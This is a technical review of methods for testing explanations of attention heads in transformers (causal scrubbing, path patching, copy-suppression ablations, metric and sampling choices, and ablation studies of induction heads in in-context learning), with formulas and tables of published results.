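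With all three restrictions in place, the loss was 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053, or about 0.194. The textbook circuit improves on heads that read the wrong text, but most of the gap remains. This result did not surprise Redwood's researchers. They had asked some of the people behind "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" to guess it, and the guesses were roughly right.

The 35% is a share of these two heads' contribution on selected tokens, measured by average loss. It does not mean that 35% of what the heads do is induction. A head that did only induction would recover little if it needed three matching tokens in a row, because the textbook circuit passes on only one. A head that attended from "bread" to whatever had followed "butter" could recover 100% without ever matching a token to its copy, because it would use the same three paths, and this experiment tested which paths matter, not what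 the head computes from them.

The choice of tokens also matters, since the researchers report lower figures when they measure the loss on all tokens. The 0.213 gap may not come only from removing the heads' help. An induction head given an unrelated text may raise the logits of words from that text, which would add to the gap.

### Four refinements

The researchers then looked for what the textbook circuit had left out.

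| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Add the usual attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. Let queries and keys use three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Treat three of them as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |

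Many first-layer heads attend substantially to the current token, so they write an altered copy of it into the residual stream. An induction head can learn to read this copy along with the original embedding. For the first refinement, the researchers let all the first-layer heads contribute in this way, but took their attention weights from the unrelated text. The induction heads could then use what the first-layer heads usually do, but not how they respond to a particular passage.

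The second refinement let queries and keys draw on three tokens instead of one, so that the heads could match several tokens in a row.

Three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, caused a further problem. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to every earlier "Democratic" as well as the current one. These all have the same embedding in the first layer, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. But attention weights taken from an unrelated text would spread over positions that hold other words, making the output wrong. The third refinement avoided this by running these three heads and the previous-token head on the original text without restrictions.

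This recovered 91%, but at the cost of explaining less, because the four heads could now do anything at all with the preceding text. The fourth refinement replaced this freedom with a definite claim, that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 supply the queries with a transformed copy of the current token and nothing else that matters. To test it, the researchers split each head's output a into two parts:

$$a = b + (a - b)$$

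Here b is what the head would write if it attended only to the current token. They took b from the original text and the remainder, a − b, from the unrelated one. They also returned to the second refinement's stricter treatment of the keys.

The result was 86%. The researchers preferred this version because it specifies more of the mechanism and holds up under more extreme swaps. The extra precision raised the loss by less than 0.003.

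An appendix adds a rule for cases where the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern, such as after "a" or "an" and around certain quotation marks. In "I've", the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The rule raised the total to 89%, though the researchers call it "clearly somewhat wrong".

Variengien asked whether the published circuit is mostly right but missing details, or only a small part of what happens. For this model, the refinements favour the first answer. The heads still compare the current context with earlier ones and copy what followed. The textbook version mainly left out some of the sources used in that comparison.

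### Objections to the percentage

The size of the percentage depends on the baseline, so percentages from experiments with different baselines are not comparable. *Causal scrubbing* uses a different baseline from the induction experiment, namely the loss when each of the model's outputs is paired with the answer to a random other example. If that loss were 5 on Redwood's text, the textbook circuit would recover 99.3%, and giving the induction heads an unrelated text would still recover 98.9%. Redwood calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid to comparison. The order of the hypotheses is the same under any fixed baseline, but a baseline set by corrupting only the heads in question makes the differences between them visible.

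Performance can also be poor when the percentage is high. Redwood applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The intact model was right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, but the loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have had a loss of about 0.57.

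The researchers replied that the model is extremely confident, so swaps that change its answer make it confidently wrong, which greatly increases the loss. A constant guess avoids such high losses but explains none of the model's decisions. They agreed that they should probably have reported the comparison. This objection applies less to the induction experiment, because its baseline is a language model that works except for two heads, and any positive figure is an improvement on that baseline.

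The same bracket experiments show that the percentage can rise for a bad reason. One hypothesis about a head recovered 77%. When the researchers made it more specific, by dividing the head's input into parts and drawing each from a different string, it recovered 84%. They concluded that the gain was spurious because mixing parts from different strings had diluted a signal that the hypothesis omitted. One remedy is to let an adversary choose among all the swaps that a hypothesis permits, and to judge the hypothesis by the worst result.

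Another limitation is that different hypotheses can predict the same results. For positive numbers, a network that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y gives the same answers as one that checks whether x is greater than y. If a hypothesis treats the whole calculation as one step, no swap can distinguish the two networks. Specifying the intermediate steps solves this, because each step then has its own swaps. Similarly, a hypothesis that specifies only paths cannot distinguish the "bread" and "butter" head from a real induction head, but one that also specifies a match between identical tokens could.

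More seriously, a false hypothesis can get a perfect score even when it predicts outputs different from the model's. Suppose the task is to report whether two bits differ, and a model returns the first bit. It is right half the time. The hypothesis that it returns the second bit is false, but swapping the first bit at random still leaves the model right half the time. The average loss does not change, because new errors on some inputs cancel improvements on others, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. This is most likely where the model already performs badly. Comparing the loss on each input separately would reveal the problem.

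### Path patching

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, developed that comparison into a method called path patching. They describe the method as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing, in which a hypothesis specifies which paths matter but not what information they carry. Each run needs only the original text and one other text. Redwood's induction experiment already had nearly this form, so the two studies differ mainly in what they measured.

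For path patching, the researchers took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging. With $L$ for the intact model's loss at a token, $L_H$ for its loss under the hypothesis and $L_0$ for its loss when the induction heads read the other text, the measure is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_H - L|}{\text{average of } |L_0 - L|}$$

In one passage, about the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival, the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction after the second "Newport" and is wrong. Under a hypothesis that weakens induction, the model gives "Jazz" a higher probability and its loss falls. Averaging the losses would count this in the hypothesis's favour, whereas taking the absolute value of each change in loss counts it as an error, because the hypothesis has failed to reproduce what the model does.

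The model appears to be the one used in the 2022 experiment, since it has the same architecture and head labels. This time the researchers used all of the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, without selecting for induction.

| Paths left intact | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 28.2% |
| Add first-layer heads that read the current token (for queries), the previous token (for keys) and the attended token (for values) | 48.6% |
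| Let queries and keys use three tokens | 55.2% |
| Let head 1.5's keys also use the attended token itself | 73.5% |

The textbook circuit again explains a minority of the effect, 28% compared with 35% earlier. The figure is lower even though this version was more lenient in one respect, since the previous-token head could read any earlier token. Both the text and the measure had changed, so it is unclear from these figures which change caused the drop.

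The last row bears on whether head 1.5 has a second function. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues believe the head also does "parroting", which means favouring words that have already appeared, regardless of what comes before them. Names such as "Newport" tend to recur, so attending to them from any position can improve prediction. This requires the keys to carry information about the attended word itself, which the textbook circuit does not supply.

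As a check, they compared results between places where induction helps and places where copying an earlier word helps, whether or not the context matches. Their published averages imply that the three-token hypothesis explains 76% of the effect in the first group and 46% in the second. The same averages give 44% for the full dataset rather than the 55.2% above, perhaps because this comparison covers only head 1.5.

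The jump to 73.5% does not by itself establish parroting. The 2022 researchers had already let the keys read the attended token, and their explanation was that the heads might do induction only when certain tokens come next. Both explanations involve the same path, so the jump fits either one. The weaker result on repeated words favours parroting, as do attention patterns in which the head attends to particular words regardless of context.

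A high score in path patching also doesn't show that the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among five identical voters. Three are enough to decide the result, so a hypothesis that names only those three would fully explain it, although the other two also vote. The score therefore measures whether the named paths are sufficient on the tested text, and gives little information about what else the model could use.

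### Tests in larger models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex. Redwood's results qualify the claim about the small model, where the circuit can perform induction but does not account for most of what trained heads contribute.

Most of the evidence in larger models comes from removing heads, which tests whether a part is necessary but not whether the named parts are enough. In a 127-million-parameter model, Fittschen and colleagues removed the two previous-token heads that supply the keys of induction head 5.8. The induction head's prefix-matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, so on random tokens it depends almost entirely on those two heads.

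Xu removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and nine from another open model, OLMo 1B. Accuracy on the induction task fell to zero in both, but it had little room to fall, since the intact models scored only 4.05% and 1.00%. Removing random heads did not reduce accuracy in either model, and in OLMo it raised accuracy to 2.20%, a larger change than the drop from removing the previous-token heads. Removing a head also removes everything else it does, whereas path patching can cut just its connection to the induction heads' keys. Huang makes a similar distinction for five heads that matter for copying in GPT-2, treating the damage from removing them as evidence of an effect but not of a mechanism.

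Heads that attend to copies of the current token also appear in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked heads through the training of three models in the one-billion-parameter class. In one of them, OLMoE, head 6.1 at first had a strong induction pattern, then lost it and became a duplicate-token head. Removing it at the end of training still lowered induction accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, more than removing random heads from the same layer did. The study also found a head that had always been a duplicate detector but was still necessary for induction. A test for the induction pattern would miss both heads.

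These heads may supply the induction heads' queries with another copy of the current token, as Redwood's heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 do, or with the position of the token's earlier occurrence, as in pointer arithmetic. Swapping only the information they pass to the queries could distinguish these possibilities, whereas removing the heads does not.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test in a large model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They split attention scores into pairs of features, as Luger and colleagues later did for the rhyming head.

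Both steps of the textbook circuit have a counterpart here, but neither relies only on token position or exact token matches. One group of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". These heads attend to "Aunt" because it is a title in front of a first name, not simply because it is the previous token. At the second "Aunt", another group of heads attends to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because a feature marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

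Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of the heads that mattered most. The model predicted other typical names for aunts instead of "Sally". The first step of the mechanism is therefore necessary on this prompt, though it passes on information more abstract than a token's identity.

A second prompt, in which the model has to follow "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", shows literal and abstract matching together. A feature for "Mary" matches one for "the token after Mary", as in the textbook circuit. Features for the names of aunts and uncles also match each other, and the two matches contribute separately to the same attention score. A hypothesis limited to the textbook term would omit the second match, much as such a hypothesis omitted the extra sources in Redwood's small model.

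Both results come from single prompts, so they do not supply a rule for other inputs, the same limit that Luger and colleagues met with the line-width head. Kamath and colleagues also had to edit the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads to stop the induction. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, editing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when the edited ones stop attending to "Sally".

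## Measuring how much of the head's effect the description explains

Swapping a head's inputs shows which information it uses. To test a claim about the head's main function, researchers also need to know how much of its effect would remain if it did only what its description says. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary web text. That head works against copying, but researchers could make the same kind of measurement for an induction head.

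### One description for two narrow labels

Researchers first noticed head 10.7 on a narrow task. Given a sentence that says John and Mary went to a store and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small predicts "John", mainly because three heads called name movers copy that name. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "John", though not enough to change the model's top prediction, so researchers called it a negative name mover. Olsson and colleagues had also seen heads in large models that attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, as induction heads do, but lower the attended token's logit. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 shows this behaviour more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

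Their description, which they call copy suppression, covers both cases. When earlier layers are about to predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. In "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves "war" as the top prediction. The suppressed prediction comes from the name movers in the sentence about the milk and from induction heads on random tokens.

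This explains how such a head can pass an attention-only test for induction. After [A][B] ... [A], induction heads have already raised the logit of B before layer 10. A head that attends to whatever the model is about to copy will therefore attend to B, even though other heads found the right position.

One theory of why training would produce a head that lowers likely predictions is that it corrects earlier heads that copy too readily. Another is that it makes the model less overconfident. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, though this could be a side effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed one such head through the training of Pythia-160M. On sentences like the one about the milk, its attention to the repeated name rose from 0.009 at step 2,000 to 0.849 at step 3,000. Its suppression of that name was negligible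 at step 2,000 and grew until the end of training. Copying came first, which fits the first theory better.

### Evidence from examples and weights

McDougall and colleagues began with the places where head 10.7 helps most. They replaced its output with its average and recorded how much the loss rose at each position. The top 5% of positions accounted for half of the head's benefit, and they drew a sample from these. A case counted as copy suppression if one token from the text met three conditions:

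- It was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before head 10.7.
- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

For the first condition, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. In 80% of the sampled cases, a token met all three conditions. The first condition is easy to meet in a long passage, where words such as "the" are often both present and likely to come next, but the third is strict, because it allows only ten of about 50,000 tokens. The sample covers only places where the head is very useful, so the 80% figure does not apply to the other half of the head's benefit or to places where the head does harm.

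They then used the OV circuit's weights to calculate what the head would write if it attended to a single token and that position held no other information. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They checked this on web text, using every pair of positions where the head gave more than 10% of its attention to the earlier one. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these pairs, so the idealised calculation is a fair guide to what the head writes in practice.

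For the QK circuit, they built a query from one token's unembedding vector, the direction that represents a prediction of that token, and compared it with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token's own. Since GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, the head could instead have been matching the current token with earlier copies of itself, as a duplicate-token head does. The match was much less reliable when they built the query from the current token, which counts against this explanation.

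### Deleting everything outside the description

The weights show that head 10.7 can suppress copying for nearly any token, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from doing so. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. They checked how closely the ablated model's predictions matched the original model's.

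The head's output at position $t$ is a sum of contributions $r_{ts}$, one from each position $s$ that it attends to:

$$r_{ts} = A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The ablation restricts this sum in two ways.

1. *Attention.* Use the logit lens to rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts them at position $t$, just before the head. Keep the contributions from the top 5% and replace the others with their average over the dataset.
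2. *Output.* From each remaining contribution, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token. If $\hat{u}_s$ is that token's unembedding vector, scaled to length 1, the part to keep is

$$r'_{ts} = \min(0,\; r_{ts} \cdot \hat{u}_s)\, \hat{u}_s$$

In "All's fair in love and", the first step keeps what the head copies from "love", because the model is about to predict "love" again. The second step keeps only the part of this that lowers the logit of "love". If the head also raised the logit of "war" directly, the ablation would delete that effect.

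They compared predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With $\pi_i$ for the intact model's probability of token $i$, and $\pi'_i$ for its probability after an ablation,

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

They averaged this over web text for two ablations, the one that keeps only the description and a baseline that replaces the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The effect explained is

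$$1 - \frac{D(\text{description kept})}{D(\text{head ablated})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intact model gives "love" a probability of 0.10. Ablating the head raises this to 0.30, while keeping only the head's copy suppression gives 0.14. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the divergence from the intact model is 0.116 with the head ablated and 0.007 with only copy suppression kept. The description then explains 1 − 0.007/0.116, or about 94%, of the head's effect.

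| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 95.2% |
| Output only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of positions where ablating the head changes predictions most | 88.1% |

Most of the loss comes from restricting the head's output, which alone lowers the score by 18.9 points. Restricting attention alone lowers it by 4.8, and applying both restrictions lowers it by almost exactly the sum. The head's output therefore does more than suppress the attended token. Part of the additional effect seems to be suppression of related tokens. In 42% of the pairs McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". They suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better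 description. A test that also preserved the suppression of related tokens would probably give a higher score.

### What the 76.9% leaves out

The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the logits. McDougall and colleagues found that most of head 10.7's effect on the loss comes through this path, but the head also influences later components. Up to half of its indirect effect goes through head 11.10, which also suppresses copying. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, 11.10 has less to suppress, so 11.10 can partly take over when 10.7 is missing.

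The figure also doesn't test whether the description predicts when or how strongly the head acts. The ablation removes some contributions, but the size of those it keeps still comes from the real head's attention weights. Someone with only the description would not know whether to lower the logit of "love" by 0.1 or by 3.

In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the unembedding directions of the tokens in the text, so that attention had to depend on how strongly each token was predicted. They left the output unrestricted. This recovered only 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% when they added related tokens and fitted two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The head must therefore use information in its query that the description omits. They think the head is still suppressing copies in most of the remaining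 failures, because it attended most to a capitalised word in 39 of the 57 worst cases out of 6,000. This is some evidence for their view, but it does not establish what the head was doing in those cases.

We can score the "when" part of a description separately, as a prediction. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features of the heads' outputs in GPT-2 small using rules such as "active if 'If' came earlier and the current word is 'then'". The paper measures how often a rule fired correctly and how many active cases it caught. Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description, so a precise account of when a head acts may be too long to serve as a summary. The test compared the strongest activations with cases of no activation, which is easier than predicting the weak activations in between.

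Finally, the test uses the model's own predictions to choose which tokens to keep. This is reasonable for a head that responds to predictions, but the filter always keeps the top 5% of tokens, even when the model assigns all of them a low probability. As a control, McDougall and colleagues ran the test on every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many others also scored above 50%, which shows how much such a loose filter can raise an unrelated head's score. A score of 55% would therefore be weak evidence of copy suppression, but head 10.7's 76.9% is stronger evidence because it exceeds every other head's score.

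### Metric, baseline and averaging

The result changes considerably with the measure of the head's effect.

| Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss at each position | 45% |

Opposite errors can cancel in the net figure, as in causal scrubbing, but not in the absolute figure, which is like the one in path patching. This matters here because head 10.7 worsens the prediction at almost as many positions as it improves it. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low absolute figure mainly to the many positions where the head has little effect. In the 1% of positions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute figure reaches 73.3%. They also note that KL divergence gives almost no weight to tokens that were already unlikely. If the head changes the probability of the right token from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the loss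 changes substantially but the divergence hardly changes.

Another reason for the gap is that, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. A description that misses half of every change leaves only about a quarter of the divergence unexplained, so it scores about 75%. Measured by the absolute change in loss, the same description would score about 50%. The two published figures are therefore closer to agreement than they look, and a description could score 76.9% while missing almost half the size of the head's effects.

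If a main function has to explain at least half of a head's effect, copy suppression qualifies by only two of these three measures. Researchers who claim to have found a head's main function need to name the measure they used, and preferably choose it before seeing the results.

The result also depends on the baseline. Here, average values replace both the deleted parts and the ablated head, which is a mild replacement. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation to test circuits in models whose weights are mostly zero, after finding that even one of the two requirements of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. The paper argues for mean ablation because swapping outputs between paired prompts misses any component whose output is the same in both, as happened with the number before a hyphen in GPT-2 small.

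A score also means little when ablating the head has almost no effect. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short programs that predict where a head attends, then used the programs in place of the heads' real attention. Across three models, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, deleting the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think these heads mostly attend to sinks and contribute little, so almost any harmless description would seem to work. A bad description can also do more damage than deletion, which would make the effect explained negative. When the researchers gave heads programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose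 by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose ablating a head causes a divergence of 0.100 at one position and 0.001 at another, and keeping only what the description covers leaves divergences of 0.010 and 0.001. McDougall and colleagues' formula averages first and then divides, which gives 89%. Computing a score at each position and then averaging gives 45%, because the description explains 90% of the effect at the first position and none at the second. Averaging first suits a claim about the head's total effect. Averaging the scores gives positions where the head barely acts as much weight as the others, and the ratios at those positions are unstable.

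### Sampling error

McDougall and colleagues report 76.9% without an interval, and recent work suggests that this omission matters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection between components of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When they repeated automated circuit searches on 100 resampled datasets, any two of the resulting circuits shared, on average, only 56% of the connections found in either. These results concern connections in circuits, so they do not show that a score for a single head would vary as much.

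An average can be precise even when the effect varies between inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a head's effects vary more in natural text. For head 10.7, 5% of positions supply half of the benefit, which implies a standard deviation at least twice the mean. The same precision would then require about 16 times as many independent positions. Positions in the same document are not independent, since a repeated name can trigger the head many times. A simple remedy is to resample whole documents, recompute both averages in the formula each time, and report the spread of the resulting scores.

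Researchers can also invalidate an interval by checking results as they arrive and stopping when the score looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. For a score between 0 and 1 with 2,000 samples fixed in advance, a standard 95% bound is ±0.030. Allowing for checks at any time widens it to ±0.070. A method that adapts to the observed variance reduced the bound to about ±0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 small, where scores varied little. These intervals apply to averages of bounded scores, so they don't directly cover a ratio of two average divergences. Asiaee also recommends a correction when researchers test many components and report the best one.

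No interval can correct a poor choice of text or ablation. In Asiaee's tests on a digit-recognition network, a simplified version agreed with the original in 94–99% of cases when up to a fifth of its internal values were swapped, but in 67% by one measure and 58% by another when half were swapped. The choice of text can also matter. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, so an average over templates may hide that a description fits some and fails on others.

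A score may also stop holding when another part of the model changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that experiments that change one head at a time generally cannot detect this. They therefore changed two heads together in the GPT-2 small circuit that predicts "John", fixing the output of a name mover and changing an earlier head that influences it. The name mover's effect on the prediction changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring for that pair of heads, though they call the result exploratory.

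### An illustrative test for induction

The same approach could test the statement "this head does induction". The experiment below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

| Choice | Head 10.7 | Illustrative induction test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to keep | The 5% of tokens in the text that the model predicts most strongly | Tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token |
| Output to keep | Decrease in the attended token's logit | Increase in the attended token's logit |
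| Text | Web text | Random documents like the training data, not chosen for repetition |
| Baseline | The head's average output | The same, then again with its output on another document |
| Effects to count | Direct effect on the logits | Direct effect, then the full effect through later layers |
| Control | Other heads in the last three layers | Other heads, and equally many earlier tokens at matching distances |

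With $w_t$ for the token at position $t$, the positions to keep are

$$J(t) = \{\, j \le t : w_{j-1} = w_t \,\}$$

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", only position 3 ("sat") qualifies at the second "cat". From what the head copies from "sat", the test keeps only the part that favours predicting "sat", and it replaces the rest of the head's output with averages. At the other eight positions nothing qualifies, so the test replaces the head's whole output with its average.

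At those eight positions, the description explains nothing by construction. The overall score is therefore the score at positions with an earlier copy, multiplied by the share of the head's total effect there. If 70% of the divergence from ablating the head occurs at these positions, and the description explains 80% of it, the overall score is 56%. Reporting both factors would show whether the score is low because the head does induction badly or because it does other things elsewhere.

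Running the two restrictions separately is just as informative. If the attention restriction alone gives 65% and both together give 30%, the head's effect comes largely from the right tokens, but the head does more than raise their logits. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues studied might give this result, since it does not always directly favour the translated word. A low score under the attention restriction alone would instead suggest that the head attends to the wrong places for literal induction. The rhyming head would score low for this reason, because "gleam" has no earlier copy.

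A wider description could include tokens that followed similar words, but keeping more tokens usually raises the score whether or not the description is right. If the test kept every token and the whole output, the score would be 100%. The control with equally many tokens at matching distances helps check whether the choice of tokens matters, especially for words such as "the", which may have dozens of earlier successors in a long passage. If 30 arbitrary tokens preserve as much of the head's effect as the 30 successors of "the", the score at that position is not evidence of induction.

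The largest change from the original test is the need to count indirect effects. Head 10.7 is near the end of the model and acts mostly on the logits, whereas well-known induction heads in GPT-2 small, such as 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, are in the middle layers. McDougall and colleagues found that heads in the first nine layers have small direct effects, with one exception, so testing only the direct path would miss much of what an induction head may do. Passing the restricted output through the later layers would include the indirect effects. It would also let those layers compensate for what the test deletes, which can make both the head and what its description leaves out look less important than they are.

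## Testing whether the model relies on the head for the function named

A head can do what its description states even if the model does not rely on the head for that function. The best-known claim about reliance is that language models get most of their in-context learning from induction heads. Researchers have tested this mainly by removing heads. Some conclude that induction heads are essential, while others find that removing them does little more damage than removing random heads. Much of the disagreement arises because "in-context learning" refers to two different abilities.

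### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measure how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text by comparing its average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the loss falls by less than 0.15 between these positions at the start of training. This drop grows to about 0.4 within a short period of training, then stays there in models of very different sizes. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but they concede that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

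Most other researchers use the term for few-shot learning. They give the model a prompt with several worked examples and a new question, and measure how often it answers correctly. After "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", for example, it should answer "slow".

Olsson and colleagues expected the two measures to correlate on average, but a single head can affect them very differently. In a long article, names and phrases recur, so copying what followed them before reduces the loss at late positions. In the antonym prompt, a head that did only literal induction would match the last colon with the earlier ones and favour "cold" and "short", both of which are wrong.

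The loss measure also misses any head that helps equally at both positions. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference between the two losses is still 0.4, even though the model now predicts much worse.

### Removing induction heads

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 single-head ablations at many points in training, all in models with at most six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all of the fall in loss seemed to come from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for models with MLP layers, because in-context learning there could also come from interactions between heads and MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues also warn that removing one head at a time can hide the importance of heads with similar functions. If either of two heads can supply "sat", removing one changes little, and an experimenter who removes each in turn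 may conclude that neither matters.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured how removing heads affected few-shot accuracy in two larger open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1%, and then the top 3%, by replacing their outputs with averages from other text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

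The experiment used invented tasks that the models could hardly have learned in training. In one, a sequence such as "X H X H" is labelled "Foo" and a sequence without the pattern is labelled "Bar". In another, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never repeated the question's pairing of a word with a category. If the question was "mango shark", for instance, the examples could not include "mango monkey", which also pairs "mango" with an animal. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The results below are for prompts with ten examples.

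| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Top 3% with matching attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letter repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% | 58.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| InternLM2, letter repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% | 61.2% |
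| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% | 83.3% |

Removing about ten of Llama's heads cut its accuracy on letter repetition from 91% to 60%, while removing ten random heads from the same layers cut it to 86%.

For the last column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that directly followed an earlier token of the same kind. In the word-pair task, a fruit could not attend to the animals that followed other fruits, and a colon could not attend to earlier labels. In the letter task, they blocked only attention to what followed labels, line breaks and colons. In Llama, blocking this attention caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads caused, and in InternLM2 it caused a larger loss than removal. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to these tasks mainly through this attention, but much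 of this attention is fuzzy induction, since "grape" and "mango" match only as fruits.

Blocking a head's attention to certain positions may do more damage than removing the head, because attention weights have to sum to one. A blocked head attends to other positions instead and may write something misleading, whereas a removed head contributes only its average output. Blocking the same number of unrelated positions would show how much of the damage comes from the redirected attention.

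Crosbie and Shutova also used existing language tasks, measuring how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy compared with none. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the examples made the model less accurate. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where removing the top 1% did not do considerably more damage than removing random heads.

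Subtracting accuracy without examples from accuracy with them helps separate a loss of few-shot learning from general damage, but the difference can also mislead. On one InternLM2 task, removing random heads seemed to reduce the benefit of examples more than removing induction heads did, partly because removing the random heads had raised accuracy without examples, which made the difference smaller.

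### Function-vector heads

The model also has to work out which task the examples show. Some heads seem to supply this information as a function vector, which makes the model perform a task even when the prompt contains no useful examples of it. To find these heads for a task such as antonyms, researchers take the following steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the end of the prompt.
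2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Record how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

With $y$ for the correct answer and $\bar{a}$ for head $a$'s average output, the head's function-vector score is

$$S(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

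averaged over prompts and tasks. The sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads is the function vector for the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead uses the heads' outputs on a single prompt, which makes it possible to compare vectors from different sets of examples.

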